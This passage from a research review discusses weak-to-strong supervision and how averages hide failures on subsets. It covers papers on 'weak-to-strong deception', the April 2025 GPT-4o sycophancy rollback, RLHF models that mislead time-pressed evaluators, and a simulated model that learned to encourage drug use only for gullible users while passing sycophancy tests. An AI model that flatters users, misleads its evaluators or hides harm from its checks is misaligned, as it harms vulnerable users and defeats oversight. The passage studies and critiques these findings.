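| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Average | 45.6% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 52.0% | 84.1% |

With plain training, the student outperformed its teacher on average across the three datasets but scored half a point lower on FMoW, a difference that may be due to chance. Adding the confidence loss raised the average further but widened the gap on FMoW to 1.4 points. Each dataset had a separate student, but the average still hides a worse result on one dataset, just as a single model's average can hide a worse result on a subset of its data.

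RAVEN, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose, uses several teachers and learns how much to rely on each:

1. Train several weak teachers from different random starting points. The results in the table use three.
2. Train the student first on the examples where all the teachers agree, giving each teacher equal weight.
3. Continue on all the examples, using a weighted average of the teachers' predictions as the label. Alternate between adjusting the student to fit these labels and adjusting the weights so that the labels fit the student.

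A teacher gains weight when its predictions are close to the student's. In most runs, the most accurate teacher ended up with the highest weight, although the method had no trusted labels to identify it. Part of the benefit comes from having more teachers. Averaging three with equal weights raised mean accuracy across the datasets from 46.8% to about 49.8%, and the full method raised it to 52.0%.

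However, RAVEN gives each teacher one weight for the whole dataset, so a teacher that is best overall but poor on a rare group keeps its high weight there. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each example, but these worked less well. The first stage can also reinforce an error that all the teachers share, because it treats their agreement as a sign that the label is right. Teachers that differ only in their random starting points are likely to share many errors, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that these teachers may not reflect the diversity of human annotators.

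In another test, the researchers trained small language models on people's preferences for helpful replies, then used these models as teachers to label pairs of replies for harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the results by comparing replies. The teacher's win rate was 59.8%, and the student's was 61.4% with plain training and 64.0% with RAVEN. A student whose teacher had learned from harmlessness preferences reached 61.5% with plain training, almost the same as the student with the mismatched teacher, though it had only a third as many training examples.

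## Preference training where the supervisor does not recognise the harm

In preference training, a supervisor that doesn't recognise a harmful reply may mark it as the better of the two, and will probably miss the same harm when it later checks the student's work. For example, if the receptionist at a doctor's surgery mistakes calmly worded emergencies for routine messages, a student that makes the same mistake will pass the receptionist's checks.

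A more worrying possibility is that a strong student chooses replies it can identify as harmful, but only where its supervisor can't. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception.

### Sorting cases by what each model knows

The test data were 4,000 pairs of replies, each with a trusted label for the less harmful one. Yang and colleagues trained a teacher and a ceiling model on 4,000 other trusted labels. They counted a pair as known to a model if the model gave the correct reply a probability of at least 75%. This sorted the test pairs into four groups:

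| | Teacher at least 75% | Teacher below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at least 75% | Both know | Only the strong model knows |
| Ceiling below 75% | Only the teacher knows | Neither knows |

They then trained two students on the teacher's labels. One learned only to avoid harm, and the other also had a conflicting goal. The second student got some pairs wrong that the first got right, and the deception score describes where those new errors fell:

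deception score = new errors on pairs that only the strong model knows / all new errors

Yang and colleagues argue that a conflicting goal should first reduce accuracy on pairs that neither model knows. Errors on pairs that only the strong model knows should come last, because the teacher can't notice them.

They introduced the conflict in two ways. In the explicit version, an extra term pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it favoured that reply during training. In the implicit version, they added 4,000 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question can also be the most harmful.

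The first experiments used reward modelling, the task on which Burns and colleagues had found the smallest gains. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The students were trained on the teacher's probabilities. Later experiments used preference optimization, which trains a chatbot directly to make the preferred replies more likely. In these, the students were trained only on which reply the teacher had chosen. The main method was SimPO, and further tests used an older method called DPO. These experiments added Mistral-7B and three Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

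### Scores that rise with the capability gap

In reward modelling, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. Most students still outperformed their teachers on average, in some cases even with the conflicting goal.

Scores were higher for stronger students under the same teacher, and lower when the same student had a stronger teacher. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in preference optimization and when they changed the 75% threshold to 70%, 80% or 85%. Halving the weight of the explicit conflict lowered the scores.

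Average scores were worse in preference optimization. Students of the two smallest teachers scored below their teachers, and students of better teachers did not consistently improve on theirs. A developer comparing average scores would have noticed a problem in those runs.

Yang and colleagues also tried three remedies:

- They trained students only on pairs that the teacher had labelled correctly with at least 75% confidence. This did not reduce the deception score.
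- They gave less weight to labels about which the teacher was unsure, which had little effect.
- They used bootstrapping, with a mid-sized model between the teacher and Mistral-7B. This lowered the score and raised accuracy, but the problem remained.

### Deception or uneven generalization

To deceive someone normally means to make them believe something false on purpose. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels the training pairs once and never checks the student's answers, so the student gains nothing by hiding an error. *When Agents Collude* (2026) comes closer to this meaning because it measures whether AI agents take harmful actions, report on them deceptively and persist when questioned.

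The way training works can explain the pattern without any intent on the student's part. Suppose the teacher gives the safer reply a probability of 55% on one pair and 95% on another, and the student has learned both figures exactly. A conflicting goal then pushes the student towards the harmful reply. Lowering its probability for the safer reply to 45% would produce an error on either pair. Under cross-entropy, the loss used in the reward-modelling experiments, this change adds about 0.02 to the loss on the first pair and 0.59 on the second, almost 30 times as much. The errors will therefore appear first on pairs where the teacher's probability is close to 50%, even if the student has no representation of what the teacher knows.

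The paper's own example fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the safer reply suggests legal help with energy costs. The ceiling model gave this reply 99% and the teacher gave it 43%. The student trained only to avoid harm gave it 53%, which fell to 30% when the helpfulness data was added. Yang and colleagues count this as a case the strong model knows, but their evidence comes from the ceiling model, which was trained on trusted labels. The student only narrowly favoured the safer reply, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

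The size of the groups also affects the deception score. A weak teacher is rarely 75% confident, and a strong ceiling model often is, so a wider gap between them puts more pairs in the group where only the strong model reaches that confidence. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect with the largest GPT-2 as the teacher and found that the deception score grew faster than the group's share of all test pairs. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

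But a pair can become a new error only if the first student got it right. Suppose the group contains 30% of all pairs, and the first student is right on 80% of the group's pairs but only 65% of all pairs. The group then accounts for 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.65, or 37%, of the first student's correct answers. If the conflict reversed correct answers at random, the deception score would be 0.37, not 0.30.

A positive score is also weak evidence by itself. Two students trained identically except for their random starting points would disagree on some close pairs, so the score could be positive even without a conflicting goal. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the size of this effect is unknown. Chance is unlikely to explain a trend that recurs across so many models, but it could explain part of any single score. The score is also a share of the new errors, so it can rise while the number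 of new errors falls.

The first remedy's failure seems to be evidence against the simple explanation, since those students never saw a wrong or hesitant label. Yang and colleagues suggest that students might infer a teacher's weak areas from the topics missing from its labels. But the filter also removed the harder pairs from the harmlessness data, so the students had little training on how to avoid harm in hard cases, and the helpfulness data made them less likely to avoid it.

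Uneven generalization therefore explains the results at least as well as deception does, and it requires fewer assumptions. A better test would be to train two students on identical labels and tell only one of them which pairs its supervisor can judge. Deception would be a reasonable description if the informed student made a larger share of its errors on the pairs the supervisor can't judge than the uninformed student did.

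Later papers have nevertheless adopted the stronger reading. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on negotiations between language models, takes the result to suggest that a gap in intelligence creates incentives to deceive. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes letting the strong model decide when it needs weak labels, and cites weak-to-strong deception as a reason this decision may be unreliable.

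The errors matter whatever their cause, because the supervisor would not notice them. But the experiments don't show that the student did worse than its teacher on these pairs. They compare the student with another student trained on the same weak labels, and the teacher's own accuracy on these pairs is low because of how the pairs were selected.

### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

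In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measure blind spots without a ceiling model or a second student. Their blind-spot score is the share of the student's errors where the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. In their main results, this means the student gives the correct reply a probability below 25% and the teacher gives it a probability between 25% and 75%.

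Osooli and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student. They trained each model either to imitate preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores its replies. They tested the four teacher-student combinations on 5,000 held-out pairs from each of two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

They looked for a warning sign in a formula that limits the student's squared error:

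student's error ≤ (√(teacher's error) + √(disagreement))²

Disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. It breaks down further:

disagreement = bias² + student's variance + teacher's variance − 2 × covariance

Bias is the difference between the models' average scores. Variance is how much one model's scores vary, and covariance is how much the two models' scores vary together.

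The student's variance predicted the blind-spot score best, with a rank correlation of 0.929, compared with 0.833 for the error limit and 0.595 for the covariance. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the settings in the same order. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation with variance was still 0.893.

The table shows all eight settings, with accuracy calculated from the published error counts. The last column gives the share of errors where both the student and the teacher were confidently wrong.

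| Dataset | Teacher's training | Student's training | Student's accuracy | Student's variance | Blind-spot score | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 50.1% | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| | Imitation | Reinforcement | 49.7% | 0.016 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| | Reinforcement | Imitation | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 53.2% | 0.088 | 45.7% | 2.9% |
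| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 50.2% | 0.025 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| | Imitation | Reinforcement | 44.0% | 0.041 | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| | Reinforcement | Imitation | 50.0% | 0.025 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.6% | 0.050 | 7.3% | 22.7% |

The students did about as well as guessing, so none of these settings has a good average that could hide a loss. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it compares how likely the model is to write each reply and doesn't directly test whether the model can judge which reply is more harmful.

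The correlation with variance is also partly built in, because a student whose scores all stay near 50% can't be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues say that their variance measures changes over three rounds of labelling by the teacher and isn't comparable with the spread of scores across the test pairs. But their table of those spreads closely matches the variances if its rows are read in reverse order, and as printed, the spreads contradict the error counts. The variance therefore seems to reflect mainly how often the student gives extreme scores, and when a student does no better than chance, about half of its extreme scores will be wrong.

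Comparing the last two columns is more useful. When both models learned by reinforcement, nearly all of these confident errors on PKU-SafeRLHF occurred where the teacher was unsure. On HH-RLHF, about three quarters occurred where the teacher was confidently wrong, so the student may have copied them. A developer could find errors of the first kind by sending the teacher's uncertain cases to an expert, but this would miss those where the teacher was confidently wrong.

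Osooli and colleagues treat the correlations from eight settings as exploratory and do not test whether reducing the variance prevents errors. They also say that their "blind-spot deception" score does not prove strategic intent.

### Fairness and robustness passed on, but not privacy

A supervisor can also have a good property that its student fails to acquire. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four such properties in small language models, mainly with a teacher of 14 million parameters and a student of 410 million:

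- **Fairness:** whether the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women.
- **Robustness to new styles:** accuracy on film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- **Robustness to attacks:** accuracy on text that someone has altered to cause mistakes.
- **Privacy:** how much of a real email from its training data the model reproduces when given the beginning.

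A property counted as passing from weak to strong if the student did better on it than its teacher and the ceiling model did better than the student. The experiments covered ordinary training, extra training for the property in the teacher alone, and extra training for it in both teacher and student.

| Extra training | Fairness | New styles | Attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
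| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Training only the teacher to resist attacks raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%. The student improved too, but no longer surpassed its teacher. When both models had extra training, fairness and resistance to attacks improved by up to 3 percentage points, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1.5%. The gain in resistance was less reliable with a larger, 70-million-parameter teacher.

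The student reproduced more of the tested email text than the teacher under all three approaches. With ordinary training, the teacher reproduced 18% of the text and the student 45%. Giving only the teacher privacy training lowered its rate to 14%, but the student's rate was still 44%. Giving both models privacy training lowered the student's rate to 26%, which was still almost twice the teacher's rate.

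This failure has a different cause from the others. Privacy training limits how much any one document can influence a model, but it protects only the documents that model was trained on. The student trained on different emails, so the teacher's privacy training did not protect them. Larger models also tend to memorize more, and even the ceiling model was no more private than the teacher. Better labels from the teacher would therefore not solve the problem.

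The fairness result also doesn't show whether accuracy fell for either sex, because a model can predict high incomes equally often for men and women while making more mistakes about one of them. Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same trend when they compared how often the model correctly identified high earners of each sex, but this doesn't show whether accuracy fell either.

### Safety scores that differ by category

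Deployed chat models also have uneven safety records. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models, covering nine areas such as safety, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They tested finished models and did not vary the training labels, so the results can't show whether weak labels caused any of the differences.

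The overall safety score is the average of nine tests, and models with similar averages can have very different lowest scores:

| Model | Overall safety score | Lowest of the nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.2 | 29.5 |

Qwen3.5-4B averaged 99.5 on seven of the tests, but scored 41.0 and 29.5 on the other two, which use OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective API to look for toxic or hateful language. The tests differ in their prompts and automatic judges, so some of this gap may come from the judging.

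The overall score on a single test can also hide differences between its categories. Grok 3 Mini's lowest score, 82.5, was on WildGuard, a test with five categories of harm. It scored above 90 in two of them and below 70 in the other three. Across all models, the average gap between the best and worst category within a safety test was 16.8 points. For jailbreaks, where the categories are mostly types of attack, the average gap was 47.0 points.

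Some of the 16.8-point gap is probably noise, because many categories are small. One of the safety tests has 550 prompts in 14 categories, or about 39 per category. A model that was equally safe in every category and answered 97% of prompts safely would still show a gap of about 8 points by chance.

Deniz and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones in each of seven families. In four families, the overall score across all nine areas rose while the privacy score fell. The largest privacy drop was from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Mini, which scored 3.8 points higher overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. On a test of whether a model reveals real people's email addresses, the score fell from 99.5 to 11.5. These models differ in size and design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

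## Chat models trained on the approval of users and raters

Weak-to-strong experiments use small models in place of human supervisors, but companies train chatbots on the judgements of real people. Some of these people are paid raters, and others are users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Training a chatbot with a reward model based on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

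Human approval is a weak label. Users' clicks cost the company nothing, and people tend to prefer correct and useful replies, but their mistakes follow a pattern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that people may favour replies that support their own views, may rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot did. A patient may well be pleased to read in a reply from the surgery's software that a dangerous symptom is nothing to worry about.

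Researchers call flattering users or agreeing with them against their interest "sycophancy". Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study of 2,405 people published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, so training on their approval would have favoured the worse adviser.

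### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training and the tests.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the weights on these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified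 the shift toward sycophancy.

Before launch, offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

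None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and personal advice was not yet a primary focus. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' impressions against positive signals from users. It followed the user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

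The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

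The A/B test and the new training signal both relied on approval, partly through the same clicks, so flattery could raise the score on both. The chest X-ray networks had a similar problem with emphysema, where the test labels repeated the errors in the training labels.

### Evidence of harm

According to OpenAI, the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The slices most at risk were therefore users in distress, those with false beliefs and those considering a rash act. OpenAI judged the model worse in these respects than the version it replaced, which makes these degraded slices. But it published no rates for either version, so the size of the loss is unknown.

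The public evidence of harm consists mainly of individual cases. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. The case shows that the model would write such replies, but not how often vulnerable people received them.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* discusses accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It notes that this pattern began before the GPT-4o update but became much worse with it, and that nobody knows how common it is. Some of the gravest cases linked to sycophantic chatbots, including a teenager's suicide, led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The update was live for only about five days, so it can't have caused all of these cases.

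### Evaluators working against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models on two tasks with trusted labels. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The trusted labels for this task came from people who had worked without a time limit. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

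For the question-answering task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

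Human evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after this training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
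| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in real correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On one version of the question task, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

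Wen and colleagues also trained models on the trusted labels. Those models became more accurate, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

However, the question-answering results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. A model trained under these conditions has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

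The three researchers reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that shortening texts is common in practice and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to read it. That is a reasonable way to study very weak labels, but most developers would give a reward model the text it needs.

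The programming result is better supported. The code also cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. They found that the starting model was correct about 35% of the time. If that rate did not change, about 65% of programs would still be wrong, and the 18-point rise in how often wrong programs were accepted would account for about 12 points of the 14-point gain in approval.

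Approval in this experiment hid a lack of progress. Wen and colleagues did not report correctness separately for each kind of question, so it is unclear whether approval also hid a loss on some of them.

### Which claims raters want confirmed

More recent work measures the bias in approval separately for each slice of the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies: HH-RLHF, from paid workers; Chatbot Arena, from users; and Community Alignment, from raters in five countries. An automatic grader scored how much each reply agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less.

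| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a valid claim is usually right, so the second row is not a concern. The last row is a concern, at least for Chatbot Arena, because its users favoured agreement most strongly when the claim was wrong and was about how to treat other people. The overall figure of 8.6 hides this. Their preference for agreement also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points to 16.3, whereas among HH-RLHF's paid workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

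Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any slice with more than 100 comparisons. If the slice of invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena had only slightly more than 100, and half were ties, the 23.4 figure would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The three datasets also differ in their users, questions and instructions, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences matters.

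### Uneven sycophancy in newer models

The clearest example of worse performance on a subset comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five language models on replies rewritten to sound warmer, then compared each with the original on questions with known answers. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

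On questions about medicine, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and trivia, the warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to be responsible. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested a style that users may reward and did not train on approval itself. Scores on standard tests also stayed level rather than improving.

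Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of conversations asked for personal guidance, and an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

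Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and, with a sycophancy rate of 25%, about a third of the sycophantic ones. But they were only 0.7% of all conversations, so doubling their rate to 50% would raise the overall rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Anthropic used these findings to write training scenarios about relationships. In a test that continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Other parts of the training also changed, so the new scenarios may not account for the whole drop. A Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic checked only a small sample of its judgements by hand.

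Sycophancy also varies with the kind of user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages from invented users. On average, the models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time with those who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised wrong agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also suspected that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

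Comparisons between such studies need care. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists reported differences by language, topic and users' ethnicity, but warns that researchers may be measuring different things under the same name.

### Weak labels or missing tests

The GPT-4o incident may have been a failure of testing more than of labels. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and one might have stopped the launch regardless of what caused the behaviour. In its first account, OpenAI also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of training, so this kind of feedback doesn't necessarily produce an unacceptable model. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison in which only the new feedback signal was removed. Wen and colleagues changed the reward and kept trusted labels for scoring, so their experiment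 is better evidence about cause, but its conditions were much less realistic.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also doubt that approval is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of it. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

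Even so, one average in their results hides a loss. In Tülu 3, preference training cut the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from 50.9% to 45.1%, but raised the rate at which it echoed users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. The mean of these and a third measure barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.3%. None of these results come from training on a reward based on users' clicks, like the one OpenAI had added.

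Missing tests also can't fully explain why the A/B test failed. It compared the new model with the old one in real conversations, so it could have included the people at risk. However, it had no trusted label for their conversations. The expert testers came closest to providing one, but there were few of them and their concerns were vague. Users could not report a problem they had not noticed, much like the model supervisors that failed to detect a harmful reply.

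A sycophancy test may also fail to detect the harm. Williams and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Mixing safety examples into training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

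The researchers had a language model write backgrounds implying that the simulated users were gullible, which probably made these users easier to recognise than real ones. The simulation still shows how a model can pass a general test but fail a small group of users, if the test leaves out the details that identify that group.

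## Slice discovery tools, and what happens when their labels are weak

Oakden-Rayner found the chest-drain problem by looking through a network's mistakes, and OpenAI overlooked sycophancy because none of its launch tests measured it. Slice discovery methods are meant to make finding such problems depend less on what one person notices or thinks to test. These algorithms search a dataset for subsets of examples that share a recognisable property and have a high error rate. They calculate the error rate by comparing the model's predictions with labels, and nearly all published tests of these methods assume the labels are correct.

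### The task

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the usual formal definition. The search starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples that it did not train on. It returns several slicing functions, each of which takes an example and its label and decides whether the example belongs to a slice. The classifier underperforms on a slice if:

accuracy on the slice < accuracy on all other examples − ε

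Eyuboglu and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points for the models they trained. They call this "degraded performance", although it involves no comparison with another model.

A slice also has to be coherent, which means that a person could say what its members have in common. A list of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but may have no common theme, while "photographs taken at night" is coherent but may contain few mistakes. The search succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one slicing function meets this condition:

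P(example is in the true slice | function selects it) > β

Here β is a threshold that the user chooses. The condition requires that most of the selected examples belong to the true slice, but it doesn't require the function to select most of the slice. A function that selects only 20 of 1,000 night photographs can count as a complete success.

### GEORGE: cluster, then train for the worst cluster

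Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, designed GEORGE for data with labels for broad classes but none for the subclasses within them. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad classes.
2. Record each example's activations in the layer just before the output, and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples within each class. The software chooses the number of clusters, splits them further to catch small groups and filters out splits that look spurious.
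4. Train a new classifier to reduce the average loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest.

The last step uses group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO), which normally requires known groups. GEORGE uses the clusters instead.

Sohoni and colleagues explain why the clusters should reveal underperforming subclasses. A classifier's prediction depends only on its internal features, so if two subclasses of the same class look identical in those features, the classifier must make the same share of mistakes on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that their features differ, and the larger the difference in accuracy, the easier the subclasses are to separate.

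On four image classification tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for GDRO with the true subclass labels. Accuracy on the worst cluster was also a better estimate of accuracy on the worst subclass than overall accuracy was. On average, it was less than half as far off.

### Domino: group by content and by type of error

Domino also describes each slice. It first uses a model such as CLIP to convert every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image's content. The model places text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have similar embeddings.

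It then groups the examples with a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden groups and looks for the groups that best explain the data. It maximises:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding of i | j) × P(label of i | j)^γ × P(prediction for i | j)^γ

When γ is zero, the method groups images only by what they show. A higher γ favours groups whose members also share a label and a prediction, such as cars that the model classified as lorries.

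Domino describes a group by averaging the group's embeddings and subtracting the average embedding for its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result from a list of thousands. For cars photographed at night, subtracting the average car embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "night".

### A benchmark with known slices

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models with known weaknesses. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs of faces and objects, chest X-rays, and recordings of brain activity, with three types of underperforming slice:

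- **Rare slices** make up 1% to 10% of a class in the data.
- **Correlation slices** arise when the label is correlated with something else in the data, as pneumothorax is with chest drains.
- **Noisy-label slices** have wrong labels for 1% to 30% of their examples.

Some settings used models trained on this data, and others used simulated predictions. A trained model can have weaknesses besides the planned ones, and a tool that found one of these would appear to have failed. With simulated predictions, the researchers could make all errors outside the planned weaknesses random.

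Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

The comparisons also raise a question about GEORGE, which clusters the classifier's own features. With trained models, embeddings from CLIP or another pretrained image model worked much better than those features on natural images. The gap was smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it in its features. On those slices, simply sorting examples by label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

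The main score is precision-at-10. For each discovered slice, the researchers take the ten examples that most strongly belong to it and count how many are in the true slice. If seven are, the score is 0.7. They keep the best score that any discovered slice achieves for each true slice, then average:

precision-at-10 = average over true slices of (highest share of a discovered slice's top ten that belongs to the true slice)

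Taking the best score favours tools that return many slices. Suppose a true slice contains 5% of the data and a tool returns 20 groups picked at random. The chance that at least one group has two or more members of the slice in its top ten, and so scores 0.2 or higher, is more than 80%. The measure also ignores everything below the top ten.

### Newer methods

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure coherence directly. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. A slice's compactness is the average number of links from its members to other members. Their method, MCSD, gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises:

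Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × (weighted number of links within the slice)

The weights can't add up to more than a fixed share of the dataset, and λ controls how much coherence matters relative to error. The table shows precision-at-10 on 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark. Spotlight and PlaneSpot are earlier methods.

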